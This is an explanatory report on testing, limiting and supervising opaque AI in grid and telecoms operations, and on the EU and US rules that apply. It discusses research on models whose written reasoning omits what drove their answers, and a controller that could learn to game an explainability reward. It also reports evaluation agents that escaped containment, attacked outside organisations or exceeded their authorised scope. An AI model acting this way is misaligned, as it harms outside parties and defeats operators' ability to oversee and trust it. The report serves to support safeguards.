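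All five people asked found the dashboard very helpful. They rated the chart of which sensors contributed most highest, because it would tell them where to send someone. They agreed that the AI should only raise alerts and never intervene. But the authors work for ABB (which built the dashboard), the plant's owner and a consultancy, and they asked for opinions without measuring whether anyone diagnosed a fault correctly. The sensor that contributed most may also be some distance from the fault, because a blocked pipe can disturb readings all the way downstream.

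Staff in both the PNNL and Boxberg studies wanted the tools to use names they recognised. PNNL's tool identified places on the grid by number, and Boxberg's labelled sensors with industry codes. A supplier could fix this quickly, and it might help staff more than a better attribution method would.

No published test appears to have measured whether explanations help grid control-room staff catch an AI system's mistakes. Comparing people with and without an AI assistant can't answer this question. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) made that comparison in a simulated chemical plant, but the assistant supplied both a suggested procedure and the cause of the predicted failure, so any benefit could have come from either.

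A better design would give everyone the same advice, make some of it wrong and vary only the explanation. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes an experiment along these lines with 180 participants, though not in a control room. Its explanations always supported the AI's suggestion, and when the suggestion was wrong they cited contradictory or ambiguous evidence. This is realistic, because an attribution program produces explanations for bad forecasts as well as good ones. Staff who see an explanation for a bad forecast may then rely on it more than they should. An operator could run such a test in its training simulator, although a group of eight would be too small to show a modest benefit unless each person saw many deliberate errors.

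### Explanations in open radio networks

Much of the telecoms research tries to explain reinforcement-learning controllers in open radio networks. These controllers divide capacity between services and decide which phones to serve next.

*EXPLORA* (2023) presents a program that runs alongside such a controller and shows the circumstances in which it takes each action. The program describes these circumstances in terms of the network's behaviour, which a radio engineer can understand, rather than the activity of individual artificial neurons. The researchers tested it on Colosseum, a very large emulator of wireless networks. That is a reasonable test of whether the program can produce explanations, but it doesn't show whether they would help staff in a network operations centre make better decisions.

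Time is a bigger obstacle in a radio network than in a grid control room. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, notes that explanations in the faster part of the radio controller may have to be produced as fast as it acts, which is too fast for staff to read them. They would be useful later, when engineers are trying to work out which of several applications caused a fault. For instance, if two applications were switching the same cell on and off, engineers could quickly find the conflict from a log of what each was responding to.

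Some researchers also want to use explanations to train the controller. *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (2023) describes a design in which a second application calculates SHAP values for the controller's recent decisions. The controller is then rewarded both for good service, such as short delays, and for making decisions that are easier to explain. This might make the controller more predictable, but it could also teach the controller to make its attributions look tidy and somewhat worsen service. An operator considering such a product should ask how the controller performs without the reward for explainability.

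Published tests with telecoms staff seem to be even rarer than those with grid staff, if there are any at all.

### Reasons that language models write

Unlike load-forecasting models, language models can give an explanation of their output when asked. Many also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. The model generates this passage in the same way as any other text, although it reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

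Researchers call an AI system's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information from the question reaches the answer. It passes through the written steps when the reasoning is faithful and bypasses them when it is not, in which case the steps may look convincing without having had much effect on the answer.

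A common way to test an AI system's explanations is to plant a hint in its input and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the shift log contains the note "probably breaker 14 again", and an AI assistant names breaker 14 as the source of a fault, giving three electrical reasons but not mentioning the note. If its answer changes when someone deletes the note, the note influenced the answer and the explanation left it out.

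Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which learn to work through problems in writing, mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Newer models may behave differently. Reasoning models still seem to explain their answers more faithfully than ordinary language models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models did substantially better, but the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with its user.

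Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several, including inserting a mistake and replacing the whole passage with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with the filler, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

Researchers disagree about what these tests have found. In experiments that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023, larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models generally did better in these experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports more doubt about larger models, which is closer to the original finding.

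*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. The written steps for a complicated switching plan may therefore deserve more trust than those for a familiar alarm, which the model might identify without them. The paper cites research in which models kept generating text long after their answer was settled.

Operators can check an assistant's explanations with a test based on a method in *Position* (2026). Suppose an assistant advises against taking a power line out of service and gives a nearby transformer's outage as the decisive reason. Staff can copy the data, change the copy to show the transformer in service, and ask again. If the assistant still objects but gives a new reason, the transformer probably wasn't decisive. The test needs few resources and could run overnight on a sample of requests.

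For many decisions, it matters more whether a reason is true than whether it produced the AI system's answer. When the California ISO's assistant cites a procedure, staff can check the manual to see whether the procedure supports the advice. The citation is useful even if the model generated the advice first and found it afterwards. Whether the stated reason produced the answer matters more after a failure, when engineers need to know what to fix.

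### Whether an operator needs an explanation at all

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also disputed the idea that interpretable models are usually less accurate, arguing that the difference is often small when the inputs are well organised and meaningful.

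Demand forecasting suits her argument well because its inputs are things like temperature and the day of the week. Suppose an interpretable model's forecasts are typically off by 2.2% and a neural network's by 2%. On a 50-gigawatt grid, the difference is 100 megawatts. The operator can work out what that much extra reserve would cost and decide whether it is worth paying for a model its engineers can correct in an afternoon. It often will be. If the gap were 2 gigawatts, the operator should probably use the neural network and check it against the interpretable model.

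Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the other side the same year. Writing about medicine, he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They needed good evidence that it worked, and he argued that demanding explanations could deprive patients of more accurate tools.

His argument is strongest for tasks such as detecting the fallen wires that ordinary relays miss. A utility can test a detector by dropping live wires onto sand, grass and asphalt under controlled conditions. Suppose a readable rule finds 40 out of 100 and a neural network finds 80, with no more false alarms. Using the readable rule would leave another 40 live wires undetected on the ground, which few people living nearby would accept in exchange for an explanation.

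Engineers also depend on equipment they can't fully explain, such as large solar inverters. Their reliance on it doesn't show that opacity is acceptable, because those inverters can behave unexpectedly in a disturbance.

People can learn to work safely with a tool without knowing how it works inside. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), which draws on observations of and interviews with UK air traffic controllers, describes how they learn where they can trust a tool and how to work around it where they can't. The tool has to behave consistently enough for people to learn its weaknesses. If a supplier retrains a model every month, its weaknesses may change, and staff could keep trusting it in situations where it no longer works. *The Black Box Problem* uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of understanding why a model's behaviour has changed after an update.

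Reliability also doesn't help much after a failure, because opacity still slows troubleshooting and recovery. An operator that accepts London's argument should therefore record the inputs, output and model version for every action.

Rudin's argument is much stronger for a controller that decides which customers to disconnect in an emergency. London would accept an opaque controller if it had proved reliable, but large emergencies are too rare to provide that proof, and a simulator includes only the failures its designers thought of. An interpretable controller would have no better record, but an engineer could read its rules before it went into service and spot a flaw, such as disconnecting customers when voltage is already too high.

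## Testing, limiting and supervising a system that cannot be explained

London would accept an opaque tool if there were good evidence that it works. For AI in a grid or telecoms network, most of that evidence has to come from tests, and no realistic number of tests can rule out a rare but dangerous error. The operator therefore also has to limit what the system can do when it is wrong, and make sure that someone or something notices the error.

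### Five stages of testing

CISA advises operators to test a system first on equipment built for testing, where rough tests are enough to begin with, then on more realistic equipment, and only then in live operation. Splitting live operation into two steps and adding a review makes five stages.

| Stage | What the operator does | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the AI against a software model of the network | Anything the simulator's designers left out |
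| Hardware in the loop | Connects real relays, controllers or routers to the simulator | Problems that appear only across a whole network |
| Running beside the live system | Gives the AI live data and records what it would have done, but blocks its outputs | How the network would have responded |
| Limited authority | Lets the AI act at a few sites, within tight bounds | Rare events, and effects that appear only at full scale |
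| Review | Decides whether to extend the AI's authority, leave it alone or reduce it | Anything nobody recorded |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is good at catching timing problems, which a simulation can miss if it pauses until the AI answers. An AI that needs 0.3 seconds is useless in a relay that has to open a breaker within 0.1 seconds of a fault.

Engineers often call the third stage shadow mode. It is safe because the AI's outputs go only to a log, but this also hides some faults. The two radio applications that kept switching the same cell on and off could have passed this stage, because the cell would never have changed and neither application would have reversed the other's changes. The log also doesn't show whether the AI or the staff were right when they disagree, so an engineer has to simulate both choices.

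In the fourth stage, a mobile operator might let the AI control 50 of its 5,000 sites, chosen so that each has neighbours outside the trial that can cover for it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing AI tools into control rooms in small steps, so that staff can learn how the tools behave and come to trust them. As at Rogers, each success can make the next step look safer than it is. Once the AI controls all 5,000 sites, no site has a neighbour outside the AI's control, so this last step needs its own tests.

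The reviewers shouldn't be the people who built or bought the system. They should write down the pass marks before the trial begins, so that they aren't tempted to accept a disappointing result afterwards. They should meet again whenever the supplier updates the model, because the earlier results came from a version that the operator no longer uses.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose an AI system makes 3,000 decisions in testing, and none of them would have done harm. If each decision has a probability p of being a harmful error, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the harmful error rate is no higher than about 0.1% per decision. This is the same 3 ÷ n limit as for years without a failure, except that n is the number of decisions tested.

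At 100 actions a day, a rate of 0.1% allows about 36 harmful errors a year. The test can't show whether the real number is that high or zero.

| Clean trials | Highest error rate they leave open | What that rate allows at 100 actions a day | Time to collect them at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 harmful error a day | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 36 a year | 1 month |
| 110,000 | 0.0027% | 1 a year | 3 years |
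| 1.1 million | 0.00027% | 1 in ten years | 30 years |

Showing that the system makes fewer than one harmful error in ten years would therefore take about 1.1 million clean trials. If one harmful error occurred during the trials, the requirement would rise to about 1.7 million. Whether such testing is necessary depends on how much harm an error would cause. Thirty-six wrongly opened breakers a year on a transmission grid would be unacceptable, whereas an operator may be able to tolerate 36 badly timed maintenance visits.

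The trials also have to be independent. A hundred decisions on one mild afternoon are closer to one trial than to a hundred, because the weather, the demand and the state of the network barely change between them. If the supplier updates the model every six months, the operator never gets close to 30 years of results for any one version.

Performance in emergencies is the hardest to test because emergencies are rare. If a grid has five serious disturbances a year, observing the system in 3,000 of them would take 600 years. Twenty similar grids pooling their records would still need 30 years. A simulator that runs one case a second can run 1.1 million in about 13 days, but this only sets an upper limit on the error rate in simulation. The real rate could be much higher if real disturbances differ from the simulated ones.

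### Proving what a neural network can do

Verification software calculates what a neural network could output for a range of inputs, instead of trying them one at a time. For example, an artificial neuron might output 2x − y, or zero if that is negative. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 1 and 4. The software calculates ranges like this layer by layer until it has one that must contain the network's final output.

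That range is often wider than it needs to be, because simple arithmetic on ranges ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always zero, but software that treated the two x's as unrelated would put the answer between −1 and 1. Better methods account for more of these dependencies but take longer to run.

Much of this research on grids concerns optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages and line flows within their limits. Neural networks can approximate the answer far faster than conventional software, but they can break those limits. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to prove how large these violations could get. The worst cases were up to ten times as bad as the worst that ordinary sampling had found, and they lay at the edges of the range of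 inputs used in training. Training a network on a wider range of inputs than it would face in use reduced the problem, and an operator could ask a supplier to take this precaution.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified neural networks for test grids of 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each network had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. One network for the largest grid had no measurable violation of the generators' power limits in 5,000 test cases, but verification could guarantee only that it would never exceed a limit by more than 38.86 units. If a unit is 100 megawatts, as is usual for these test grids, that is nearly 3,900 megawatts on a grid with a normal load of about 13,200. When the researchers penalised the worst-case violation during training, the guaranteed maximum fell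 to 4.11 units, or about 410 megawatts.

These figures are ceilings, and nobody has found an input that produces an error of 3,900 megawatts. For a different kind of network on the same grid, the ceiling was 3,820 units, about 29 times the grid's entire load, mainly because the calculation was so loose. Giraud and colleagues also stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds, so more computing time might lower the figures. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) criticises this kind of screening as computationally demanding and too pessimistic, though it accepts that a model with an average error below 1% can have worst cases orders of magnitude larger. An operator with 5,000 clean tests and a ceiling of 3,900 megawatts knows only that the true worst case lies between the test results and the ceiling, which isn't enough to justify letting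 the network set generators unsupervised.

Verification can also show how much measurement error a neural network tolerates. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, tested neural networks whose connections follow the layout of the grid. They checked whether the predicted voltages would stay within the permitted range if the power readings were slightly wrong.

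| Test grid | Predictions proved safe with readings off by up to 0.1% | With readings off by up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 buses | 99.2% | 82.7% |
| 39 buses | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| 118 buses | 91.5% | 76.8% |

In the remaining cases, the software either showed that a prediction could leave the range or gave an inconclusive result. With the larger error, each case on the 118-bus grid took about 17 seconds. The method is therefore practical at that size, but a national grid can have thousands of buses.

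A proof like this covers only the property the researchers chose. If the real voltage is dangerously high and the network predicts a normal one, the prediction still counts as safe. Tumlin and colleagues also verified a network that predicts whether a failure will cascade. They could often prove that small errors in the readings wouldn't change its answer, but the best version was right in only about 81% of test cases.

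A failed verification is easy to recognise, because the software returns either no verdict or a uselessly high ceiling, but an operator can easily miss that a valid proof has stopped applying. Giraud and colleagues varied demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. If a heatwave pushed demand to 105%, the guarantee would no longer hold, yet the neural network's output would look normal. The operator therefore needs a separate check that current inputs are within the verified range. A similar proof for a control-room chatbot is unlikely soon, since these neural networks have at most 750 hidden neurons and large language models have billions of adjustable numbers.

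### Limits enforced outside the model

An action limit restricts what an AI system may do and is enforced by separate equipment or software. It works without anyone understanding the model. Limits on software that saves energy at radio sites might keep at least one cell on in every area, allow no more than 20 sites to change in a minute and require basic coverage to stay on during a flood warning. Stewart and colleagues argue that AI on the grid needs engineering controls matched to the consequences of an error, and that actions such as autonomous protection may need a conventional fallback and a manual mode.

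Limits can greatly reduce how much testing an operator needs. Suppose a limit blocks 99% of the harmful commands an AI system sends. The system can then make a hundred times as many errors without causing more harm, so the requirement drops from 1.1 million clean trials to about 11,000, or less than four months at 100 a day. The operator can test the limit by sending it harmful commands, and if it blocks 300 in a row, the 99% figure is reasonable. This works only if the test commands resemble the mistakes the AI would make. The AI and the limit also must not depend on the same sensor, because a fault in it could make both fail together.

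Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can trim a generator setting to keep it within its limits, but can't do the same with a voltage or a line flow, because these depend on what everything else on the grid is doing. To limit voltages and line flows, the separate software has to calculate the effect of each command before passing it on, which requires accurate data about the grid.

A limit that checks commands one at a time can miss their combined effect, as with the 200,000 home batteries that all start charging in the same second. That failure would show up in the grid's frequency but not in any battery's log, so someone has to limit the total charging load. A limit that is too tight could block the right response to an emergency, which would appear as a burst of blocked commands during a disturbance. If the log shows no blocked commands for months, either the AI is behaving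 well or the limit has stopped working. Sending a forbidden test command every week would show whether the limit still works. Staff may also loosen a limit because it keeps interfering with their work, so the operator should record every change and who approved it.

An AI system must not be able to change its own limits, and telling an agent to stay within them is not enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cyber security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents took part. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its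 authorised scope in internal tests. None of these agents was running a grid or a telecoms network, and a demand-forecasting model can't do any of this. But an agent that can log in to network equipment needs an account limited to the devices its task requires and a separate system to check its commands. The operator should test those barriers too, since some of these agents escaped environments that were meant to contain them.

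### Watchdogs, drift and fallback

A watchdog is a separate device or program that monitors a regular signal from the AI system, and raises an alarm or switches to the fallback if the signal stops. In 2003, a watchdog on FirstEnergy's alarm system could have alerted staff within minutes that alarms had stopped arriving.

A watchdog can miss a partial failure. The part of the program that sends the signal to the watchdog may keep running after the model has stopped reading new data, and the only symptom may be a suspiciously steady output. A better design regularly gives the system a problem with a known answer, such as a fake alarm that it should pass on to staff, and checks the output. The watchdog can also break, usually without any sign, so staff should occasionally stop the AI on purpose to check that the watchdog reacts.

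Drift is harder to catch, because a drifting system keeps running and most of its outputs may still be good. CISA suggests statistical process control, which flags results outside their normal variation. For a demand forecast, it makes sense to count the hours with large errors as well as track the average error. If errors above 10% normally happen about once a month and are independent of each other, three in one week would occur by chance only about once in 11 years. Errors in consecutive hours of the same heatwave are related, so such a cluster is a reason to investigate, not proof of drift.

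For some tools, operators learn too late, or never, whether a prediction was right. If a model predicts that a transformer will fail and the utility replaces it, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. The operator can still compare each day's inputs with the training data, because this doesn't require knowing whether the predictions were right. It should keep the original training data as the baseline. A monitor that compares each month only with the month before can miss years of slow drift, because no single month's change is large enough to trigger an alert.

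Some AI tools also give a confidence score with each recommendation, and an operator might fall back whenever the score is low. PNNL (2023) suggests caution. It found that an AI program became much better at assessing its own decisions after people had spent a few hours judging them. In some analyses, the confidence score was twice as accurate when a person supplied it. Suppliers should therefore have to show that low scores go with wrong answers.

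CISA tells operators to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, but doesn't propose any numbers. For example, a grid operator might switch to its conventional forecast when the AI's error exceeds 5% for three hours in a row, and switch back only after the error has stayed below 3% for a day and someone has found the cause. If it used the same threshold for both, it could keep switching between forecasts whenever the error hovered around that level.

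The fallback may be in worse condition than the AI because nobody has used it for two years and its settings no longer match the grid. It may also have to take over a network that is already in a bad state. If an energy-saving AI fails after switching off half the capacity in a city, a fallback that changes nothing will keep that capacity off, while one that switches thousands of cells back on at once could set off a signalling storm. Regular drills can reveal these problems. The operator can switch the AI off for an hour at a quiet time and compare the results with an ordinary hour, then use a simulator to repeat the drill under busy-day conditions. These drills also give the operator practice for permanently withdrawing a live system.

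### How much time staff have

Operators often rely on human approval to catch what the other safeguards miss. Like any other safeguard, human approval has a failure rate, which operators can measure.

The most basic requirement is time. Mussi and colleagues describe the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line is heating up and its protection will disconnect it in 20 minutes. If the remedy is to increase a power station's output, which takes 12 minutes, staff have eight minutes to decide.

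*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents an assistant fast enough to use within those eight minutes. It recommends actions in less than three seconds and shows their likely effect on the grid, and nothing happens until staff confirm one. But if a proper check takes five minutes, staff can check only one recommendation before the deadline, so they would have to guess if a storm overloaded several lines at once. The developers originally trained the AI to control a grid by itself, so it is an assistant mainly because staff must confirm its actions.

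Human approval gives no protection in faster events, such as the last 13 seconds before the blackout in Spain and Portugal. If a supplier says a person supervises a system that acts in seconds, the operator should ask what that person could do in that time, and should rely on limits and conventional protection rather than on the person's supervision.

### Over-reliance and false alarms

Staff with enough time may still accept bad advice. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of what AI-driven decisions do. This concern comes from financial markets, where AI is already widespread. CIGRE also surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators, but it asked where they used AI and what obstacles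 they faced, so the survey doesn't show how often staff rely on AI too much.

Experiments with people in control rooms give only indirect evidence. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, which used a simulated chemical plant, participants who followed the AI's recommendations more closely were also more aware of the situation and considered the AI more helpful. Those who trusted it more reacted faster. This could mean that good advice helped people work quickly, or that people who trusted the AI spent less time checking it, and the two explanations would look the same until the advice was wrong.

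The PNNL operator who ignored his tool's repeated advice to disconnect customers is a more encouraging case, but that advice was easy to doubt. Corey Fallon, who led the PNNL study on confidence scores, says that some recommendations are "a real head-scratcher". These are probably less dangerous than a switching plan that looks just like last week's but has one breaker wrong, because staff are more likely to accept that plan.

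An operator can measure how often staff catch bad advice by including some plausible examples in its training simulator. Suppose eight staff each see five bad recommendations among many good ones, and between them they catch 36 out of 40. That is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 77% to 96%. If the AI made 36 harmful errors a year, staff would let through between one and eight of them. They would probably do worse at work than in the simulator, because people stop looking for errors they almost never see. The operator could check by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation into an ordinary shift, provided separate software stops it from reaching the equipment.

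If the operator also wants to know whether the AI helps at all, it could borrow a design from *Managing the unexpected* (2025), another study in a simulated control room. The researchers divided participants into four groups of 23, with support ranging from no alarm filtering to an AI assistant. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer alarms. Most grid operators couldn't find 92 staff for such a test. The study's own participants were not grid staff but people with a background in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25.

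False alarms also wear staff down. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real problems occur. Suppose an anomaly detector checks 10,000 devices a day, two of which are faulty. If it finds 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy devices, staff will get about 100 false alarms a day and about two real ones. A supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate, but after a month staff would be ignoring it. The operator's records would show staff dismissing alarms within seconds, including some that later prove to be real.

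*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) proposes giving AI assistants an "attention budget", which treats the attention of control-room staff as a limited resource. An operator could write a similar limit into a contract, such as no more than three false alarms per shift. It would also have to set a minimum for real faults found, since a supplier can meet any limit on false alarms by making the detector less sensitive.

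### Keeping manual skills

Staff who rarely work without AI are likely to get worse at working without it. Stewart and colleagues also worry that growing reliance on AI could condition people not to understand the grid that the AI depends on. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how quickly grid or telecoms staff lose these skills, so each operator has to make its own.

The operator should start running these exercises before it introduces the AI, so that it has a baseline for later results. If staff could resolve a simulated overload in seven minutes without AI, and two years later the same exercise takes them eleven, they can no longer meet the eight-minute deadline in the earlier example. The operator should also assess new staff separately, because the average may hide the weakest results. Experienced staff can draw on years of manual work, but someone hired last year may never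 have done the job without AI.

Staff who lose these skills are less able to take over when the AI fails and to notice when its advice is wrong. CISA recommends training people to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or what they can see and hear at the equipment. Regular shifts without AI would also help, but they cost money and give up whatever the AI does better, so managers will be tempted to cancel them when the control room is busy. An operator that has cancelled most of these shifts in the past year shouldn't count on manual operation as a fallback.

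## What laws and regulators require

In late 2026, neither European Union (EU) law nor US federal law requires a grid or telecoms operator to get permission before using an opaque AI system. Much of the detailed advice is voluntary, including the joint guidance from CISA and its partners and the G7's list for suppliers. An operator usually breaks no law if it cancels the shifts its staff work without AI, or never tests the limits on what its AI can do. The binding rules mostly penalise operators for blackouts or blocked emergency calls, whatever the cause. A rule is most useful against the risks of opaque AI if it brings a system to a regulator's attention before the system fails and lets the regulator stop its use.

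### What counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity or the running of critical digital infrastructure, which covers public telecoms networks, data centres and cloud services. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and redefined "safety component".

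A component can now qualify because its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It can also qualify because its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the supplier intended. AI used solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's draft guidelines define high-risk AI more narrowly. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), AI counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and the company using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments give to providers of essential services. The same model could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. Companies don't have to tell suppliers that they have this status,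 though they can demand a compliant product when they buy.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that still pointed to the draft guidelines in September 2026, gives examples.

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts electricity demand, while other systems handle safety | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No |
| Warns the control room of a likely power cut, as one of several safeguards | No |
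| Detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Watches a grid's communications for cyberattacks | No |
| Predicts load on a digital network or optimises the network | No |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |

Some of these distinctions would be hard to apply. The Commission treats an anomaly detector as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it flags anomalies for staff to check. Staff could easily use one tool both ways in the same shift. The Commission also excludes the imbalance forecasts from the high-risk category, although it accepts that their errors can affect grid stability.

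There may also be an argument that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover the AI that could do the most damage. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* reproduces the Act's explanatory note, which describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A fire alarm fits that description, but autonomous grid control, which Stewart and colleagues gave their highest risk ranking, arguably doesn't, because the grid would depend on it. The part of the definition about dangerous failures should still cover it, but the final guidelines need to make that clear.

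Energy-saving software at radio sites raises the same problem. The draft examples put network optimisation outside the high-risk category, but an error in this software during a flood could stop people calling for help. A mobile operator shouldn't rely on the examples here, because guidelines can't override the Act.

### The duties, and who is exempt from what

The Act divides duties between the supplier and the operator. An operator that builds its own high-risk system takes on both sets.

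| Subject | The supplier must | The operator must |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Articles 9 and 26) | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system, throughout its life | Monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the supplier and regulator if it appears dangerous |
| Logging (Articles 12 and 26) | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Instructions (Articles 13 and 26) | State the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Follow the instructions |
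| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can override or stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Registration (Article 49) | Register the system at national level | Nothing further for critical infrastructure |
| Serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | Report them to the regulator | Inform the supplier first, then the regulator |

These duties would give operators much of the information they now have to negotiate for. They wouldn't require anyone to be able to explain a particular output. Article 13 requires that staff be able to interpret what the system produces, but it requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". A supplier could probably meet that standard with a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

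Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, so nobody independent has to check a system before it goes into service. Regulators can later demand documents and, as a last resort, source code, and they can order a supplier to withdraw a system. They can therefore stop a dangerous product, but only after they have found a reason to look at it. If a supplier decides that its product isn't a safety component, it generally doesn't have to register the product or justify the decision.

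The Act also exempts critical infrastructure from three provisions that would have made AI more visible to the public:

- Article 27 makes some organisations assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Operators don't have to do this for critical-infrastructure systems.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but not when the system belongs to the critical-infrastructure category.
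- Article 49 keeps these systems out of the EU-wide database and sends them to national registers instead.

A household that an AI controller disconnected in every power shortage couldn't use Article 86 to find out why.

Under the incident rules, suppliers must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. A supplier could argue that a serious blackout that ended the next morning was reversible and so didn't have to be reported. A separate rule requires suppliers to report a death within ten days. In both cases someone has to suspect that the AI contributed, which is harder if its operator can't trace what it did.

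### When the EU duties start

The duties in the table don't apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. Until December 2027, the Act's main requirement for operators using AI in grids or networks is that they support their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment adds that operators needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

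Systems already in service before the start date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of those systems. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a fault-location tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model in 2030 without meeting the duties, provided the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

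This gives operators a reason to buy early and suppliers a reason to leave old designs unchanged. A model may need retraining as data centres change demand patterns, but it is unclear when retraining would count as a significant change to its design. A supplier might put off a useful update to avoid the new duties.

### What NERC's standards cover

The US has no comparable AI law for grid companies, but NERC's reliability standards are mandatory, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them. A legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) leaves open whether a violation caused by AI carries the same legal exposure as one caused by a person. It notes that companies can face large penalties for unintentional violations, so blaming its software may not protect a power company. Having a compliance programme, reporting the violation and cooperating with investigators can all affect the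 penalty.

NERC's cybersecurity standards come closest to revealing AI before it fails. Mondaq lists three that apply to AI connected to operational technology: CIP-005 on outside access, CIP-007 on system security and CIP-010 on configuration changes. An auditor checking compliance with CIP-010 could find an AI product's name and version in the company's records, but those records wouldn't necessarily show that the product contains a model or what it does badly.

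The main test for whether these standards cover a computer is if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool that opens breakers would clearly meet this test, but one that makes forecasts for the next day might not, even though a wrong forecast could leave the grid short of reserves the following evening.

Mondaq also warns that frequent model updates could make the change-management rules hard to follow. If a supplier retrains a model every night, the company could have 365 changes a year to authorise and document. If the company decides that new model weights within the same software version don't count as a change, its records would miss the updates most likely to alter the model's behaviour.

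Another NERC standard, PRC-004, requires companies to investigate relays that operate wrongly on the transmission grid. This could expose a faulty AI relay before it made a worse mistake. However, a company can close the investigation by declaring that it found no cause, and an opaque relay would make that more likely.

NERC can order urgent corrections when a violation threatens the grid, and these orders could require switching off an AI system. But NERC has no general power to ban a model for being opaque. Its standards mostly don't cover local distribution lines, which state regulators oversee.

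### Arizona asks questions, Montana asks for a policy

According to Mondaq, as of August 2026 no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened an inquiry.

Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson of the Arizona Corporation Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on 24 March 2026 (docket AU-00000A-26-0060). She asked regulated electricity and gas utilities and the larger water companies how they use AI, including in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment (*Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026). The commission promised a workshop before the end of the year, and Mondaq expected it in October. The commission doesn't appear to have published any findings yet.

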